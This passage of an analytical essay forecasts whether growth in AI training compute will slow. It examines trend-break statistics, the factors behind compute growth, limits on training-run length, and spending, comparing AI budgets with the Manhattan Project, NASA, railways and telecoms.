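|---|---|---|---|---|
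| 1.49x a year | Twofold | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 2x a year | Twofold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 3x a year | Twofold | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.49x a year | Fivefold | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Twofold scatter is optimistic because it allows only for the error that Sevilla and colleagues expected in most of their estimates, and developers also chose to use different amounts of compute. The cross-validation error for the top 10 was about 0.5. If Epoch AI measured this error in squared orders of magnitude, which fits the spread of its data, the typical miss was about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or fivefold.

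The forecaster can recover some of that precision by fitting a line through many models, because their errors partly cancel. Missing disclosures leave fewer models to fit. About 20 models in Epoch AI's table entered the running top 10 in the year to early September 2024, but only six did in the following year. The table has no figure for GPT-5 or for any version of Gemini after 1.5 Pro.

With fivefold scatter, independent errors and a known earlier trend, 20 estimates a year would separate 5x from 1.49x growth by two standard deviations after about 12 months. With six a year, reaching two standard deviations would take about 18 months, and reaching three would take two years. These are best cases, because in practice the forecaster also has to estimate the earlier trend and the date of the break.

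Epoch AI's 2024 procedure could not have found a very recent break. To keep the fits stable, Epoch AI excluded any break date that left fewer than ten models on one side. At six new models a year, the latest break that the procedure can find is about 20 months old. Even with more data, the estimates for recent years were imprecise. For all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the estimated growth was 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The bottom of that interval is almost exactly the rate that a plateau implies.

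A long pause can also end suddenly. On the revised figures in Epoch AI's table, Google's translation system GNMT held the record in September 2016 with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Three years later, the record was 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, only a third higher, while growth of 1.49x a year would have more than tripled it. A forecaster who assumed twofold scatter and extended a trend of 5x a year from GNMT would have found the record more than six standard deviations too low by early September 2019, which would have looked like conclusive evidence of a plateau. GPT-3 arrived in May 2020 with 36 times as much compute as that record.

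GNMT was far ahead of most other models in 2016, so a trend line that started from it was too high from the beginning. The same may be true of a trend line that starts from Grok 4. If the scatter is twofold, Astra's estimated compute is 1.7 standard deviations below that line and about four times as probable on the plateau path as on the trend. With fivefold scatter, it is only 1.3 times as probable. The pause should raise a forecaster's probability of a plateau somewhat, but it is much shorter than the one that GPT-3 ended.

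No statistical test can identify the cause of a pause, so it cannot distinguish a wait for new data centres from a lasting shift of chips to other uses.

### Growth after earlier breaks

| Break | Direction | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010, milestone systems | Slope up, no visible jump | 4.4x a year |
| 2015 to 2016, large-scale systems | Level up at least 10-fold, then a lower slope | 2.3x a year (1.6x to 3x) |
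| About 2018, top 10 without AlphaGo systems | Slope down | 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| About 2020, top 10 language models | Slope down | 5x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) |

None of these breaks led to growth as slow as 1.49x a year. Only the interval for the large-scale systems comes close, and it is based on 16 models that the researchers selected for their size. This counts against a pure plateau as the default forecast after a slowdown and better supports a kink to a rate well above 1.49x.

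The evidence is limited because the four breaks come from overlapping data and so aren't independent. Any growth that eventually stops will also have continued after every earlier break, so this history doesn't rule out the next one leading to a plateau.

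## Separating repeatable growth from one-time gains

The sources of growth give forecasters some indication of whether the next slowdown will end in a plateau, which they can't infer from past breaks in the trend. A developer can buy more chips every year for as long as it has the money, but growth from lengthening training runs or raising the share of its chips used for a single run has to end, because neither can increase indefinitely.

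### The factors behind the growth

The hardware method of estimating a training run also shows where growth can come from, because it multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

When quantities multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add. Each factor's share of the growth is therefore the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the logarithms. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to three of the factors, using 63 models released since 2018 that ranked in the top 10 by training compute at release.

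| Factor | Growth a year (10th to 90th percentile) | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x to 1.91x) | 0.23 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) | 0.18 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x) | 0.15 | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | 0.56 | |

Training compute itself grew 4.17x a year in the same data, compared with 3.65x. The gap arises because developers disclose different details about different models, so Epoch AI had to fit each trend to a different subset of the 63 models. For the models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

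Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth.

The dollar version of the identity has only two factors:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

With spending per run growing 3.5x a year and price-performance growing 1.49x, spending accounts for 76% of compute growth on a log scale. The two versions divide the same growth differently. A longer run on rented chips costs more, so it counts as spending in the dollar version. A faster chip improves price-performance only if its speed rises by more than its price.

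### How long a training run can get

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived a limit on training time from the cost of starting too early. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by date T. If it buys chips and starts training at date S, each dollar yields

F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

Here H₀ is the initial price-performance of chips and g is its continuous growth rate. Waiting gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years.

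With chips improving at g = 0.281, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and a developer largely has to commit to a method at the start. Adding an estimate of progress in methods raises g to 0.822 and shortens the best length to 1.2 years. If budgets are also rising and the developer can't add chips during the run, the best length falls to 6.5 months.

Epoch AI later updated the rates to 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for price-performance. The limit on training time is then 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

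This update ignores rising budgets because developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run. But those chips still have to run the old training method, which is a reason to start later. Sevilla and colleagues analyzed this case in a May 2026 addition, where the limit falls from 1.2 years to 10.2 months on their original rates. The same formula gives about 6.4 months with the updated rates and spending growing 3.5x a year.

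Developers also gain little from lengthening runs toward the limit. At the updated rates and with a fixed budget, a four-month run achieves 80% as much as an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day, after allowing for better chips and methods. Six-month and twelve-month runs each achieve 94%.

Developers probably don't choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI, compared the theory with data on 95 training runs. On average, the runs used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years and cost roughly twice as much per operation as the best available hardware. Researchers also said that they couldn't predict new chips well enough to plan around them. The longest run took six months, which was within all but the shortest of the theoretical limits. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher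 agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

Astra reportedly trained for three to four months, so run length could grow another 1.6x to 2.9x before reaching 6.4 to 8.6 months. At 1.4x a year, it would get there between early 2028 and late 2029. Epoch AI's date of May 2027 therefore looks early, unless Astra's run was unusually short.

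### Growth without longer runs

If training time stops growing and the other trends continue, training compute will grow about 2.4x a year (1.69 × 1.41). Over five years that is a 77-fold increase, compared with about 640-fold at 3.65x a year. Epoch AI separately found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year. This supports the 2.4x estimate because supercomputer performance doesn't depend on how long each training run lasts.

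But 2.4x is at the low end of the plausible range. Dividing the measured 4.17x by the growth in training time leaves 2.7x. For language models since 2020, dividing the fivefold trend by 1.4 leaves 3.6x, which would be a much milder slowdown.

Epoch AI points out that developers could make up the loss by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over more clusters. To replace the growth in training time entirely, they would have to increase the number of chips 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. The largest data centres have recently grown almost fast enough to support this. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a run that always filled the largest site could grow 3.3x a year without getting longer.

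Developers can also train a model across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Using several sites removes the limit set by the largest building, but the developer still has to pay for all the chips. If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would therefore depend more on spending.

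### Giving one run a larger share of existing chips

The number of chips in a run can grow even if nobody builds more of them:

chips in the run = chips in the world × company's share × run's share of the company's chips

Both shares have a maximum of 100%, so growth that comes from raising them must eventually stop.

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai have all spent only a small part of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. If OpenAI raised its share to MiniMax's, its final runs could grow 2.4-fold with no increase in research spending, but this would be a one-time gain.

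At OpenAI, the largest training run's share of compute seems to have shrunk instead. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its largest training run grew only about 3x a year between GPT-4 and Astra. If both rates are right, the largest run's share fell by about a quarter each year. Some of that decline came from using more compute to serve customers. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024.

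Astra was trained on chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The share during training was probably lower because the company kept adding capacity. Even if a single run never takes more than half of a developer's chips, OpenAI could raise the share at least 3.5-fold, though this would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

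### Taking compute from the rest of the industry

The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by renting a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the total is probably still less than half. The rest serves smaller developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

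If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. Supply could limit them sooner. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly added chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will also settle towards 2.5x a year. With supply growing 2.5x a year and their own compute growing 4x, the two companies' share would rise from 20% to 100% in about three and a half years.

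Some of this consolidation is already under way. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone amounted to a 25% increase, though the deal added nothing to the world's total computing power. By November, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

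Once the leading developers can't raise their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4x annual growth from that point would require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

### Lower precision and better utilisation

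Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the number of operations the same hardware can do per second, although each one is less exact. Moving to 4 bits could double it again if training still works with such coarse numbers, but each of these moves can happen only once.

Epoch AI's estimate that speed per chip grows 1.41x a year already includes some of these gains, because it uses each chip's speed at the precision of the training run. When a developer doesn't disclose the precision, Epoch AI assumes 16 bits on chips that support it. If the run actually used 8 bits, Epoch AI would count its chips at half their actual speed, and growth in recent years would look too slow.

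It is unclear how many developers have already switched to 8-bit training. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* argues that 8-bit is probably now standard for pretraining at the frontier, since Nvidia designed its new Rubin chips to favour it. According to Epoch AI, earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely. Developers that have already moved to 8-bit can get at most one more doubling from 4-bit arithmetic.

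Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so it could rise at most 2.5-fold from the 40% that outsiders often assume. The achievable gain is smaller, because chips never sustain their peak speed throughout a real training run. Reinforcement learning may even lower utilisation. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

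| Source of growth | Recent level | Assumed limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 to 4 months (Astra) | 6.4 to 8.6 months | 1.6x to 2.9x |
| Largest run's share of OpenAI's chips | At most 14% (Astra) | 50% | At least 3.5x |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute | 15% to 20% | 100% | 5x to 7x |
| Numerical precision | 8 or 16 bits | 4 bits | 2x to 4x |
| Utilisation | About 40% | 100% | 2.5x |

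Nobody is likely to reach all of these limits. More modestly, a developer could lengthen its runs from four months to six, raise the largest run's share of its chips from 14% to 25%, and double its share of the world's compute. Together, this would multiply the largest run's training compute by about 5.4. If the world's supply grew 2.5x a year, these changes would sustain 5x annual growth in the largest run for about two and a half years. One-time gains can therefore temporarily hide a slowdown in the growth of supply.

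### When spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, estimated in 2025 how far growth would fall once developers could no longer raise their budgets. He compared the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips due at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. Total computing speed rises from 7.2 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is growth of about 3.55x a year.

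He then separated the effect of higher spending from the effect of better chips. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, including buildings and networking, and he estimated that the computing hardware at Abilene cost $22 billion to $28 billion. Cost therefore grew by about 2.35x a year. Computing power per dollar improved by about 1.4x a year between the two systems, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate.

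If costs kept rising at that pace, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, training systems would grow only 1.4x a year, as computing gets cheaper. They would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4x a year the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

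The 3.55x rate compares the sizes of training systems, but a single run may use only part of a system. OpenAI trained Astra at Abilene on about 100,000 chips, a quarter or less of the number in Nesov's calculation. This does not affect his estimate of 1.4x after funding levels off, which depends only on price-performance.

One reader objected that 1.4x was too low and proposed a breakdown based on chip production. The reader expected that in the near term, chip designs would improve 1.35x a year, production would grow 1.65x and the share of chips used in the largest run would grow 1.5x, for a total of about 3.4x. After the slowdown, the share would stop growing and the other two rates would fall to about 1.2x and 1.3x, for a total of 1.56x. Nesov agreed that about 1.55x was plausible if investment still grew 10% a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete by about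 2045 instead of 2050.

Lower profit margins for chipmakers could provide another one-time gain. Nesov estimated that this could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, equivalent to just under three years of growth at 1.4x a year. Another reader suggested that chips improve partly because companies spend more each year on developing them. If chip sales stopped growing, that spending might stop growing too, and even 1.4x could be too high.

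A plateau in spending would also relax the limit on training time, because developers would lose less by starting early. If price-performance improved 1.4x a year and training methods stopped improving, the best run length would be three years by the formula 1/g. Nesov likewise expected runs to lengthen once growth slowed. Going from his assumed 3.5 months to a year would multiply training compute by 3.4, as much as cheaper chips would add in three and a half years. Training compute could therefore grow by well over 1.4x a year for a time after spending levelled off.

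Epoch AI suggests that developers add chips faster or combine several sites, but this doesn't answer Nesov's argument, because both require more money. Either would help only if budgets kept rising, as they have so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (August 2026) examined Anthropic's construction plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. This is consistent with Nesov's forecast of a slowdown in the last years of the decade.

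### Which growth can continue

Growth in training time is a one-time gain because it has to stop even if budgets keep rising. It supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Gains from utilisation, precision and the two shares also have to stop, but the decomposition doesn't show how much growth they supplied, because it includes lower precision in the figure for speed per chip and a larger share of existing chips in the figure for the number of chips.

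Increases in the number of chips accounted for 41% of the growth and depend mainly on spending. Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, the number of chips has no fixed maximum. It is limited by how much developers can pay and how quickly suppliers can build. The remaining 27% came from faster chips. On a flat budget, faster chips add computing power only to the extent that speed rises faster than price. In Nesov's figures, a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but costs about 1.2 times as much to install, so the same money buys about twice the computing power.

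If run lengths stop growing but spending keeps rising as it has, training compute should grow roughly 2.4x to 3.6x a year. If spending levels off as well, the rate eventually falls to about 1.4x to 1.55x.

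## Comparing with the budgets of large science projects

Spending per training run has grown about 3.5x a year, and most of the growth in training compute depends on that continuing. To judge how long it might last, forecasters compare it with a reference class, a set of past technical efforts whose budgets also rose quickly. They usually pick famous government projects such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Spending on most of these rose for two to seven years and then stopped outgrowing the economy. Some budgets then collapsed and some roughly held, while the atomic bomb led to a permanent programme that cost more each year than the original project.

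### Seven budgets and their peaks

The table gives spending in 2008 dollars, the unit used in the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The figures for the Superconducting Super Collider, the Human Genome Project, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the European physics laboratory CERN are approximate.

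| Programme | Start to peak | Yearly spending at the peak | Peak share of US GDP | Size of the rise | About ten years after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1944 | $9 billion | 0.4% | From almost nothing | $12 billion (successor agency) |
| NASA | 1959 to 1966 | $30 billion | 0.8% | 4.4x from 1962 | $11 billion |
| Federal energy research | 1974 to 1980 | $7 billion | 0.1% | 2.5x the average of other years | About $3 billion |
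| Super Collider | 1988 to 1993 | $0.7 billion | Under 0.01% | About 5x from 1989 | Nothing |
| Human Genome Project | 1988 to 2003 | $0.5 billion | 0.004% | 11x | $0.45 billion (successor institute) |
| NIH | 1998 to 2003 | $31 billion | 0.24% | 1.8x | $27 billion |
| CERN, while building the Large Hadron Collider | No clear peak | $1 billion | Not meaningful | Little or none | $1 billion |

Spending on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings peaked well before either project succeeded. By mid-1944, a year before the first bomb test, the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen 28% by 1969, the year of the first landing. Spending peaked early because both projects had to pay for their factories or rockets first.

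NASA's spending growth also slowed for several years before it stopped. Yearly outlays in OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* rose 103% in 1963, 63% in 1964, 22% in 1965 and 17% in 1966, then fell 9% in 1967. A forecaster who averaged the growth since 1962 would have expected a rise of nearly 50% in 1967, while one who relied on the most recent changes would have been much closer but would still have predicted a rise.

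### The Manhattan Project's share of GDP

Published figures for the Manhattan Project's share of the economy range from 0.4% to 4.5%. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | Spending in the peak year, divided by that year's GDP |
| 0.5% | The mid-1944 rate of $100 million a month, kept up for a year |
| 0.9% to 1% | The whole wartime cost of about $2 billion, divided by the GDP of 1945 alone |
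| 4.5% | All spending on nuclear weapons around 1952, including bombers and other delivery systems |

The Manhattan Project figure to compare with a year of spending on AI is 0.4% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service uses it, as does *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Carey used 1% to estimate what a government might spend on a single AI experiment, but his source divided three years of spending by one year of GDP, which more than doubles the share. The venture investor Tunguz gives 0.9% of GDP for the project's peak year, but the amount he lists beside it, $36 billion in 2025 dollars, is roughly the cost of the entire project.

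The 4.5% figure comes from a footnote in Carey's post. It is nuclear weapons' average share of the defence budget from 1947 to 1952 (30%) multiplied by defence's share of GDP in 1952 alone (15%). The United States was fighting in Korea in 1952, and defence took a much smaller share of GDP in the late 1940s, so 4.5% is too high for most of the period.

The Congressional Research Service dates the peak in Manhattan Project spending to 1946, but the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Brookings counts $1.89 billion through the end of 1945 and the Congressional Research Service counts $2.2 billion through 1946, which leaves only about $0.3 billion for 1946. The Congressional Research Service's own percentages are also inconsistent with a 1946 peak. If the peak was 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, federal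 spending must have been about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946 it had fallen to about 25%.

Estimates for NASA vary for similar reasons. The Apollo programme alone cost $3.0 billion in 1966, or 0.4% of GDP. NASA as a whole spent $5.9 billion that year, or 0.7% to 0.8% of GDP, depending on whether GDP is measured over the calendar year or the government's fiscal year. Carey's figure of about 0.5% uses a NASA budget of $4.5 billion, which probably leaves out construction and administration.

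The country could have paid more than any of these shares. In 1944, the United States spent 37.8% of GDP on the Second World War, by Tunguz's figures. Brookings puts the cost of the Manhattan Project through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars and wartime spending on tanks at $64 billion. The government stopped at 0.4% because that was roughly what the bomb required, and it might well have spent more if the bomb had been more expensive.

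The Manhattan Project far exceeded its early cost estimates. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the eventual cost. The science administrator Vannevar Bush later guessed $400 million when he asked President Roosevelt to approve a larger effort, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. Secrecy helped spending pass both estimates because most of Congress didn't know what it was paying for.

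### How each rise ended

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in 1945, and spending fell quickly after the war. Its factories deteriorated and the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. Spending rose again after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Time magazine reported that the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project's plants, was spending $2 billion a year by its tenth anniversary. That was about 0.4% of GDP, the same share as at the wartime peak, although the money also paid for work on civilian reactors.

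Weapons spending then stayed high for decades. *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* (Brookings Institution, 1998) puts the average at $3.64 billion a year from 1948 to 1991, excluding the production of uranium, plutonium and tritium. Those materials cost another $165 billion through 1995, or about $3.4 billion a year. If both figures are in 1996 dollars, like other figures from the same Brookings project, the total was about $7 billion a year. The Manhattan Project had averaged $5.4 billion a year from 1942 to 1945.

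The United States spent $5.48 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, or 29% of all its military spending, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book *Atomic Audit* in Issues in Science and Technology. Building the weapons accounted for 7% of the total and deploying them for 56%, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs US Nuclear Weapons Program*, which includes some projected future costs. The Manhattan Project accounted for about 0.4%. These are outside estimates because the government has never published a full accounting, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes elsewhere. A forecaster in 1946 could have been right that the wartime project was over and still failed to predict nearly all the spending that followed.

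NASA also became permanent, but with a much smaller budget. After inflation, its spending fell by almost half between 1966 and 1970 and by nearly two-thirds by 1976. By 1991 it had partly recovered to about $20 billion (in 2008 dollars), two-thirds of the peak. By 2025, NASA accounted for 0.35% of federal spending, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget*. Congress began cutting the budget before the first Moon landing, when the most expensive development work was largely done and the Vietnam War and domestic programmes were competing for money. The landing then removed the main reason to restore it.

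Federal energy research had no such moment of success. Congress raised spending after the 1973 oil embargo, to an average of $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980. Spending then fell steadily during the 1980s as oil prices dropped and the Reagan administration withdrew support. In the other years between 1974 and 2008, it averaged $2.7 billion a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research all rose rapidly and then declined rapidly.

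The Superconducting Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in Texas, with a ring 87 kilometres around. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it after spending about $2 billion. The Cold War had ended, Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and most states stood to gain little from the project.

CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and built it on an annual budget that stayed close to a billion Swiss francs. To do this, CERN reused an existing tunnel, cut other work, borrowed money and took until 2008 to finish. Construction went only as fast as the budget allowed, so spending never rose sharply and then collapsed.

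These decisions strongly affected the record for collision energy. The Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago, reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts in the mid-1980s. The Super Collider would have reached 40 trillion around the end of the 1990s. Without it, the record barely rose until the Large Hadron Collider passed the Tevatron in late 2009. When a field has only one or two machines at the frontier, a single cancellation can delay growth in the record by more than a decade.

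The Human Genome Project's budget grew for about 15 years, longer than any other in the table, though from a very small base. After the project finished in 2003, the budget of the institute that had led it stayed about the same, but researchers could sequence far more genomes each year because the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to less than $10,000 by 2013. Of all the cases, this is the closest to the level-shift reading.

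Congress had planned to double the NIH budget over five years, and the rapid growth ended on schedule. The budget then grew more slowly than prices, losing about 13% of its value by 2013, but most of the increase lasted. Laboratories had expanded expecting further growth, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% to below 20%.

The level-shift formula assumes that spending holds steady after the jump, as it roughly did for the NIH and the genome institute. Spending can also fall, as it did for NASA and energy research. If spending on the largest training run declined as NASA's budget did, losing 64% of its value in ten years, or about 10% a year, training compute would still grow about 1.35x a year with price-performance improving 1.49x a year. No comparable improvement made the next particle accelerator cheap enough to build on a smaller budget.

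### Price's argument that growth must level off

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the general case for saturation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that the number of scientists and scientific papers had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling every 10 to 15 years, while population and the economy had grown more slowly. If both trends continued, there would eventually be more scientists than people, so the growth of science had to slow well before it used up the available people and money.

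Price expected the growth to follow a logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and then bends towards a ceiling:

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here S is spending, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the time when S reaches half the ceiling. Well before m, the formula is close to the exponential Ke^(r(t − m)). A high ceiling with a late midpoint then fits the data as well as a low ceiling with an early one, so past growth is very little evidence about the ceiling or the midpoint.

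If spending on training runs follows such a curve and initially grows 3.5x a year, r is about 1.25, and raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only ln 10 / 1.25, or 1.8 years. When spending reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing about 3.1x a year, and estimates of training costs are too uncertain for anyone to notice the slowdown. About 1.8 years later, spending is at half the ceiling and growing 1.9x a year. On this curve, a forecaster would have two years or less between the first visible signs of saturation and a major slowdown.

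Price's forecast held up well for spending. He thought science had probably passed the midpoint of its growth in the 1940s or 1950s. American spending on research and development peaked at about 2.8% of GDP in 1964, the year after his book came out. It fell to about 2.1% by the late 1970s and didn't exceed 3% until around 2020. But the number of published papers kept growing by several percent a year, so research output can keep growing even when research's share of the economy does not.

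He also recognised that growth doesn't always end at the first ceiling. One of his examples was particle accelerators, whose energy had risen roughly tenfold every six to eight years since the 1930s. Each type of machine soon reached its limit, but physicists kept inventing new types, so the series of flattening curves combined into a nearly straight line on a chart. A forecaster who studied any single type would have predicted a plateau too early. The overall growth eventually slowed too, when each new machine required more money than one country would pay.

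Price's argument applies with more force to AI spending because it is growing much faster than science did. At 3.5x a year, the cost of a training run, starting at between $500 million and $1 billion, would equal the annual output of the American economy after about eight or nine years. Unless AI itself transforms the economy, growth at that rate has to end before then, and it could end several years sooner.

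### How well the comparison fits AI

Most of these projects had one buyer. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports American and British researchers' argument that the Manhattan and Apollo projects served a single government customer and didn't need individuals or companies to adopt their results. The Congressional Research Service likewise contrasts them with energy research, whose results had to succeed commercially. AI developers sell to companies and the public. Their revenue could support rising spending long after a government would have cut funding, but customers and investors can also withdraw faster than Congress usually does.

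The Manhattan and Apollo projects also had clear end points in a working bomb and a crewed Moon landing. AI developers have no agreed finishing line, and each new model gives competitors a reason to train a better one. The nuclear weapons programme after 1949 is a better match in this respect than the Manhattan Project, because it was a race with a rival. However, an open-ended goal doesn't guarantee steady funding. Energy research was also open-ended, with several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its budget fell once oil became cheap.

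The Manhattan Project's budget paid for a whole industry, so its closest AI equivalent is the construction of data centres, not the cost of a final training run, which covers only a few months' use of them. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculated that about 80% of the money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. By his figures, capital spending on plant made up 73% of the total cost and operations 27%.

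The same breakdown helps explain why budgets for projects like these drop so sharply. A factory costs much more to build than to run, so spending can fall by more than half without any loss of production. If AI developers stopped expanding, their construction budgets would collapse in the same way, but they could keep training models of the current size on the chips they already owned until those wore out or became obsolete.

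Choosing famous projects biases the comparison. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they were unusually large, concentrated efforts with dramatic endings. Spending that rises for decades without a clear finish is usually called an industry and left out. Chip factories are an example. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, or grows 1.19x a year. Costs have roughly followed this rule since the 1970s, growing much faster than the economy.

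Unlike the public projects, chip factories resemble AI in that private companies pay for them and each generation earns the revenue that pays for the next. Yet even this example doesn't support assuming that AI spending will keep growing 3.5x a year. If spending grew 1.19x a year and price-performance improved 1.49x a year, training compute would grow about 1.8x a year. This would be a kink in the trend, with growth slowing to a rate somewhat above the level-shift reading and far below the current trend.

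### Railways and telecoms

Private investment has also produced large booms that ended suddenly. Tunguz estimates that American railway investment reached 6% of GDP in 1870 and telecoms investment 1.2% in 2000. Both figures are rough, and the railway one is especially uncertain because economists had to reconstruct the period's GDP. But they suggest that private companies can invest a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project or NASA did.

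Railway building collapsed after the financial panic of 1873, when investors stopped buying the railways' bonds. It recovered within a decade, and railways built even more miles of track in the 1880s than in the earlier boom. The network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to 93,000 in 1880 and kept expanding until 1916, when it reached 254,000 miles. Someone who predicted in 1875 that the boom was over would have been right for that decade but would have badly underestimated the final network. However, railway investment didn't return to its earlier level as a share of the economy.

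The telecoms boom ended when companies had borrowed heavily to build networks that few customers yet needed. American telecoms investment fell by roughly half in the three years after 2000, and several large companies went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing quickly because the unused cables were already in the ground and new equipment could send many signals down a single fibre at once.

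These booms ended when lenders and shareholders no longer expected an adequate return, a cause that doesn't appear in the histories of the public projects. Finance depends on expectations, so it can disappear while the technology is still improving and its use is still rising. Evidence that AI systems are getting better or gaining users therefore doesn't rule out a fall in spending on them.

### From past cases to a probability

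These histories are most useful for estimating what happens after a rapid rise in spending ends. Spending did not outgrow the economy over the following ten years in any of the six public programmes that had such a rise. The nuclear programme came closest, because its share of GDP ten years later was about the same as at the peak. This count excludes CERN, whose budget never rose much.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a small count into a probability. If something happened in s of n past cases, the rule estimates its probability in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Six out of six gives 7/8, or 88%. Counting the nuclear programme as an exception would lower this to 75%.

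The private cases are less one-sided. Spending on railways and telecoms stopped outgrowing the economy after it peaked, while chip factories have kept getting more expensive. Two out of three gives an estimate of (2+1)/(3+2), or 60%. AI investment has more in common with these cases than with the public ones, but with only three cases, replacing one could move the estimate by 20 percentage points. The public cases aren't independent, since five of the six depended on the same American budget process after 1945.

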